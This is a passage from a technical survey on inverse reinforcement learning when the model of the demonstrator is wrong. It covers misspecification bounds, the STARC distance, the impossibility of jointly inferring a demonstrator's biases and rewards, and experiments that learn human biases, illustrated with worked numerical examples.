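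For example, someone with $\gamma = 0.90$ is indifferent to a loan of 90 now that requires repaying 100 at the next step, since $90 - 0.90 \times 100 = 0$, and with $\beta = 1$ takes such loans half the time. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.91$ values the loan at −1 and expects the person to accept it only 27% of the time. It therefore infers that borrowing itself has a reward of 1. For a loan a hundred times larger, it would infer a reward of 100. Even a small error in $\gamma$ can therefore cause a large error in the inferred reward if the loan is large enough.

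Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect, especially if the reward depends on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate use a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right can land straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. One reward function might give 1 for any of these landings, while another might give −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on this floor. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it. A learner that is wrong about the floor cannot choose between them.

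### How close is close enough

These results treat reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts the same as a disaster. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead ask whether the learned reward is within some distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. Plain Euclidean distance would be misleading, since doubling all rewards moves them a long way without changing any ranking. They use a measure called the STARC distance:

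1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Pick the version with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If someone switches to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward, the loss under the true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance. There is also a matching lower bound, so whenever the distance is large, some such switch causes a large loss.

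By this measure, the softmax models tolerate an error exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would predict for some nearby reward function. Skalse and Abate calculate that the distance stays within 0.1 as long as this nearby function differs from the true reward function by no more than about 20% of the true function's length, after removing shaping and scale.

A demonstrator model with the wrong discounting or the wrong transitions still fails. However slight the error, it is impossible to guarantee a distance between reward functions of less than 0.5. The 2024 paper describes a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by its own formula, perpendicular reward functions are 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That angle is still far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

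The same paper proves that small changes in behaviour can also cause the largest possible error. A walker who prefers the dry path by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the muddy path by 0.01 takes the dry one 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. This error matters little here, because a walker who gets the wrong path loses only 0.01, and the STARC distance doesn't account for the size of that loss. Skalse and Abate agree that reward functions so close to zero are unlikely, but show that fixing the overall size of the rewards doesn't remove the problem. Shaping can make a reward function large without strengthening anyone's preferences.

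This is all worst-case analysis, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail. The loan example depends on large sums. If no one could borrow more than 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would distort the value of a one-step loan by about 0.1. Restricting the reward class can therefore help, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, provided the true reward function satisfies the restriction. In an extreme case, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

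### Small errors in a model of a person

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for rewards with a few unknown parameters $\theta$. They too begin with a bad case. When actions are continuous, any finite record could have come from a demonstrator who nearly matches the assumed model in every state, but whose parameters maximum likelihood gets badly wrong.

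To construct such a demonstrator, Hong and colleagues add narrow spikes of extra probability at exactly the recorded actions. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1 and generally prefers low numbers, but oddly likes numbers extremely close to 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide with the recorded choices.

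Their positive result assumes that the log likelihood is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some $c > 0$. The argument is short if data are unlimited. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $\hat\theta$ the most likely ones. Moving from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta^*$ must raise the relative entropy by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2$, and relative entropy is never negative, so

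$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D(\theta^*)$$

Here $D(\theta^*)$ measures how badly the assumed model would predict the person's behaviour if the learner knew the true reward. A better model of the person lowers this limit. The limit is on the squared error, so halving the limit on the parameter error itself requires reducing $D(\theta^*)$ to a quarter of its value.

In the discounting example, the true delayed reward is 1.5. Given that reward, the learner's model predicts that the person takes the immediate reward 41% of the time, but the person actually takes it 56% of the time, so $D(\theta^*)$ is about 0.045. If the learner considers delayed rewards between 0 and 2, $c$ is about 0.16 and the squared error can be at most 0.56. The actual squared error is 0.44, so the bound is fairly tight, but the learner still ranks the two rewards in the wrong order.

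Hong and colleagues also limit $D(\theta^*)$ in terms of the error in the discount factor. If the person uses $\gamma^*$, the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, and no reward exceeds $R$ in size, then

$$D(\theta^*) \le \frac{2|A|R}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

For the same example, with $R = 2$, this gives 64, more than a thousand times the real figure. A similar formula covers people who misjudge the transition probabilities. These formulas show that the error shrinks as the model improves, but they are too loose to determine whether a given model is good enough.

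### Experiments with biased demonstrators

To see what happens on average, Hong and colleagues simulated people with particular biases. On an 8-by-4 grid, the demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint with a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a reward of 3, which the learner had to infer. Three in ten moves went in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too often, while others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed they had neither bias. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the relative entropy, and small biases never caused a sudden large error.

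They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. The learner's error was roughly proportional to how unusual the demonstrator's behaviour was, both for demonstrators who misjudged the thrusters and for those who were still learning to play.

Ten people also played a version of the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to copy them, then gave the learner a series of demonstrator models that mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one. The inferred landing position became more accurate as the human share of the mixture increased. This is encouraging, but the last model in the series was the exact policy that generated the data, so the error there was bound to be small. A researcher who improves a psychological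 model in one respect might make it worse in another. Every experiment also had only one unknown parameter, so a wrong model had few ways to distort the reward.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested a wider range of biases in random decision problems and in simulated driving. Assuming Boltzmann choice when the person had some other bias made the inferred rewards much less accurate. But the learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. For a short-sighted driver, assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none. Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a guarantee in such cases, but the typical error can fall substantially.

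Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward function and for not establishing when strong concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, a small grid where moving up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between. Strong concavity also fails whenever the likelihood has a flat direction, as it does under potential shaping, because $c$ is then zero and the bound is vacuous. The two sets of results are compatible. With unrestricted rewards, a small error in the model can move the estimate a long way in directions that the data barely constrain. A reward class with one well-chosen parameter may have no such directions, so the case for optimism depends on confidence in that class.

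### When a wrong reward still gives good behaviour

People who want a robot to do a job may not care whether its reward function matches the demonstrator's. If the fit is perfect, following the fitted policy in the same environment amounts to behaviour cloning, so a wrong reward does no harm in that environment.

A robot that optimises the learned reward may do better or worse than the demonstrator. In the discounting example, the robot always takes the immediate reward, which raises the average value from 0.89 to 1 by the person's own discounting, even though the inferred reward is wrong. More generally, as the table of harmless errors shows, optimising the reward learned under the Boltzmann model gives an optimal policy if the demonstrator's most frequent actions are the best ones. The walker at the fork does not meet this condition. If his random choices are mistakes, he averages 0.18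 by going left about a third of the time, while a robot that optimises the inferred reward always goes right and gets 0.

It also matters whether impatience is part of what the person wants. If the person would endorse $\gamma = 0.9$ on reflection but acts on 0.5 out of weakness, the delayed reward is really worth 1.35, and a robot that always takes the immediate reward of 1 repeats the person's mistake.

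In new environments, assuming the wrong noise level adds an error to the guarantees of Villin and colleagues that is proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. The guarantees therefore weaken less for skilled demonstrators than for unskilled ones.

Transport planners who want to predict the effect of a toll or a road closure need more than a model that fits existing data well. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that accurate predictions of held-out trips support only claims about similar trips. They argue that showing a model has recovered people's preferences requires interventions, or data whose true parameters the researcher already knows. In the discounting example, a fee of 0.5 payable when the delayed reward arrives would test the learner. With this fee, the person would take the immediate reward 62% of the time, while the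 learner predicts 67%.

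## Learning the demonstrator's biases together with the reward

If a wrong demonstrator model leads to wrong rewards, an obvious response is to estimate the model from the data too. The learner would then work out both what the walker wants and how he goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support both inferences. They call the demonstrator model a planner, and their argument has three premises:

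1. Behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward function. In symbols, $\pi = f(r)$, where the planner $f$ contains all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and errors.
2. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.
3. A preference for simple explanations doesn't favour the true planner and reward over the false ones.

They conclude that the learner needs some assumption about $f$ or $r$ that it can't get from watching the demonstrator.

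### Three explanations of the ten journeys

The second premise has a one-line proof. For any policy $\pi$, there is a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is, so every reward function fits. Other planners also fit the walker's eight dry mornings and two muddy ones:

| Planner | Reward for dry path | Reward for muddy path |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with $\beta = 1$ | 1.39 | 0 |
| Softmax with $\beta = -1$, which makes worse paths more probable | 0 | 1.39 |
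| Takes the dry path 80% of the time, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations have the same likelihood, 0.0067. Once $\beta$ can be negative, we can no longer tell from the journeys which path the walker prefers. The best way to help him depends on which explanation is right. If the first is right, the farmer should board over the mud. If the second is right, the walker loves mud but usually picks the wrong path, so the farmer should close the dry path.

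Watching the walker in other environments won't separate the first two explanations. If the farmer boards over the mud, both predict that the walker will use each path half the time. In general, negating the reward function and making the planner treat every reward as its negative leaves behavior unchanged in every environment. This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which a change of environment can expose. The third explanation can also fit any observation, because its planner can include a separate rule for boarded paths.

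*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. This is a problem only for someone who has to act on the walker's preferences rather than just predict behavior, and no compromise between the possible reward functions is safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

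### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior. A prior that favors simplicity would help if "he dislikes mud and mostly avoids it" counted as simpler than the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and reward.

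Take any pair $(f, r)$ that produces the policy $\pi$. A short program can apply $f$ to $r$ to get $\pi$, and another can turn $\pi$ into a planner $f_\pi$ that ignores its input. Therefore

$$K(f_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(f, r) + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that cover the length of these short programs. The planner that ignores rewards is therefore never much more complex than the true explanation. The same reasoning applies to a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for everything else. Negating the true planner and reward adds only two minus signs.

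This holds even when the demonstrator's behaviour has a simple cause. Suppose a dislike of mud explains the walker's routes through a thousand different fields. The shortest description of his behaviour is then probably a softmax rule plus a penalty on mud. The degenerate explanation can use the same program, with the whole program labelled "planner" and the reward set to zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to record the exact strength of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove the conjecture, and a proof would need a definition of a reasonable planner and reward, which nobody has. But their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the learner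 can't identify the true pair even if the degenerate pairs are only equally simple.

Even a "small" increase in length can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs added ten bits, the mud-lover would be about a thousand times less probable than the mud-hater. However, this advantage depends on the programming language, and one with minimising built in might make the mud-lover's planner shorter. A simplicity prior may therefore favour one explanation for a reason unrelated to the walker.

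### Evidence from outside the record

People report different values when the questions in a survey are reordered, so a person may not have a single reward function. That would only make the learner's task harder.

A more promising reply is to look at how the demonstrator decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has an even better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. This works only if one knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

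Asking Alice what she wants would be easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so a planner that gets everything backwards could make her say the opposite. The learner therefore has to assume either that people usually say what they mean or that they usually manage to avoid what they dislike. Either assumption would rule out the hypothesis that Alice loves mud.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to such assumptions, which they call normative. They note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and infer that people must share assumptions of this kind. So their result doesn't show that learning preferences is hopeless. A well-founded belief that most people dislike wet feet is legitimate evidence about this walker, even though it doesn't come from his ten journeys.

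### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a few assumptions can go. They used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, so training can adapt it to the demonstrator's way of planning. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. Since that doesn't rule out the negated explanation, they added one of two further assumptions:

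- **Some rewards are known.** The learner trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

The tasks were 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Of the six simulated demonstrators, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other two put too much weight on immediate rewards, and only one of them took this bias into account when predicting its own later choices. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred reward function, as a percentage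 of the maximum. The table averages their results separately over the six demonstrators without noise and the six with noise.

| Demonstrator model | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
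| Learned with neither extra assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility argument. The planner and rewards together predicted behaviour best, but the rewards themselves were almost worthless. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, this method predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the method that started from an optimal planner. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between explanations.

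The learned planners did better overall than the fixed models, but the near-optimality method seems to have learned more about noise than about bias. A learner that knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy could have picked the better fixed model each time and scored 86.6% and 84.8%, almost the same as that method. Knowing some rewards made more difference, raising the score for the two noisy demonstrators who overweighted immediate rewards to about 99%, compared with 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

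Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network to plan lowers performance much more than learning the planner raises it. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87%. This comparison overstates the exact algorithm's advantage, because the algorithm had the right model of that demonstrator. It averaged only 72% across all twelve demonstrators and scored 9% for the noisy version of the optimal one.

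### Writing down particular biases

Instead of learning an arbitrary planner, the learner can consider a few specific biases and estimate how strong they are. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward $d$ steps away by

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

Someone who discounts this way may make a plan and then abandon it. Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut shop three steps away has a reward of 10, and a vegetarian café one step beyond it has a reward of 18. At the start, the café is worth $18/5 = 3.6$ and the doughnuts $10/4 = 2.5$, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café only $18/2 = 9$, so the person goes in. Someone who foresees this might take a six-step route to the café that avoids the shop,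 since $18/7 \approx 2.6$ is still more than the 2.5 the doughnuts are worth at the start.

Evans and colleagues use Bayesian inference to jointly estimate the rewards, the beliefs, $k$, the noise level and whether the person foresees temptation. In one example, a person eats doughnuts on two occasions and takes a detour to the café on a third. A model without inconsistent planning infers that the person prefers doughnuts and attributes the detour to noise. The fuller model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Its noise parameter can't be negative, so it can't represent a demonstrator who systematically picks the worse option.

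When Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. They describe this as a majority, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%. The result does show that many people don't simply count choices. The comparison can't show that the model or the human judges were right, because they may share normative assumptions.

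A short record of behavior also has several possible explanations. When the judges didn't know what the person on the detour believed, some suggested a false belief instead of a wish to avoid temptation. The person might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed, in which case the detour is evidence that they wanted noodles.

Biases can also make demonstrations more informative if the learner knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational demonstrator moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which reward is larger.

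### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

In sport, the reward is often much easier to state than the beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that a server wants to win, and use the direction of each serve to infer what the server believes. These beliefs are about the chance that a serve to the left, to the right or at the body will land in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both can depend on the score and on the directions of recent serves. They use maximum likelihood to estimate 32 parameters for these beliefs and one for the noise.

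Knowing the reward makes it possible to infer a demonstrator's false beliefs from their choices. Suppose a player serves left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the noise level is 0.01 in units of winning probability. Under the softmax model, the player must believe that serving left raises the chance of winning by $0.01 \times \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.004$, or 0.4 percentage points. If serving left actually wins 10 percentage points more often, the player's belief is wrong. If the reward were unknown, the player's choices could instead be explained by enjoyment of serving right.

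Anderson and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to ten pairings of elite players. The version in which the server plans only to the end of the current point fitted best in four pairings, the one in which he thinks only about the current serve in three, and the one in which he plans for the whole service game in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves with no theory of planning did better than all three. They estimate that the best possible serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. They attribute most of these shortfalls to servers' wrong beliefs, since even planning one point at a time would be nearly optimal if the beliefs were accurate.

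This conclusion depends on the server caring only about winning and on the receiver not adapting. A server may know that left is currently better but still go right sometimes so that the receiver can't prepare. The estimated beliefs are also a compromise, because the likelihood includes both the directions of the serves and their results, and the same parameters have to fit both.

### Demonstrators who differ in patience or skill

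If several demonstrators want the same thing but plan over different horizons, comparing them can reveal their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* explains this by counting equations. With rewards that depend only on the state and $K$ softmax demonstrators, there are $K|S||A|$ equations for $(K+1)|S|$ unknown rewards and values. For ten states and two actions, one demonstrator gives 20 equations for 20 unknowns, while three give 60 equations for 40 unknowns. A wrong set of discount factors would then have to satisfy the extra equations by coincidence. However, some equations may repeat others, so having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the discount factors can be identified. This may be why every pair of discount factors fitted the two demonstrators in the toy problem described earlier.

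The paper also proves that maximising a discounted likelihood can give the wrong answer here. If the learner can choose $\gamma$, a smaller value moves the log probabilities of later steps, which are negative, closer to zero. This can raise the total even if the fit gets worse. An undiscounted likelihood avoids this problem.

With perfectly optimal demonstrators, the method recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values, because a range of values can lead to the same best policy. The order is enough to identify which of several doctors focuses most on immediate changes in a patient's condition. But this comparison assumes that the doctors share a reward function, and a doctor who seems impatient may instead be more worried about the side effects of a long treatment.

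*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who start out badly and improve over time. In one version, the demonstrator has "no regret", meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero. In the other, its behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Assuming improvement helps distinguish a reward from its negation, because a demonstrator who gets better at avoiding mud would be getting worse if its goal were to find mud.

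### Known aims and unknown beliefs

Even if the observer knows the reward and the demonstrator is optimal, behaviour may not reveal enough about the demonstrator's beliefs to predict what the demonstrator will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system that has learned the exact effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer can see those effects and how good each outcome is, but not the causal model the system uses to predict what would happen elsewhere.

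One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment A, and half do well on treatment B. The AI then has to treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The data don't show how the other three fifths would respond to the treatments while on the drug, because whatever caused their poor blood pressure may also affect how well the treatments work.

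The AI could therefore believe that anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients taking the drug would do well on treatment A, and anywhere from 20% to 80% on treatment B. Its estimate of A's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. All of these beliefs fit its past behaviour, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, suppose a share $q$ of patients has healthy blood pressure without the drug. Treatment A then succeeds for at least $q$ of all patients, and treatment B for at most $0.5q + (1-q)$. The AI is certain to choose A only if $q > 0.5q + (1-q)$, which means that more than two thirds of patients have healthy blood pressure without the drug.
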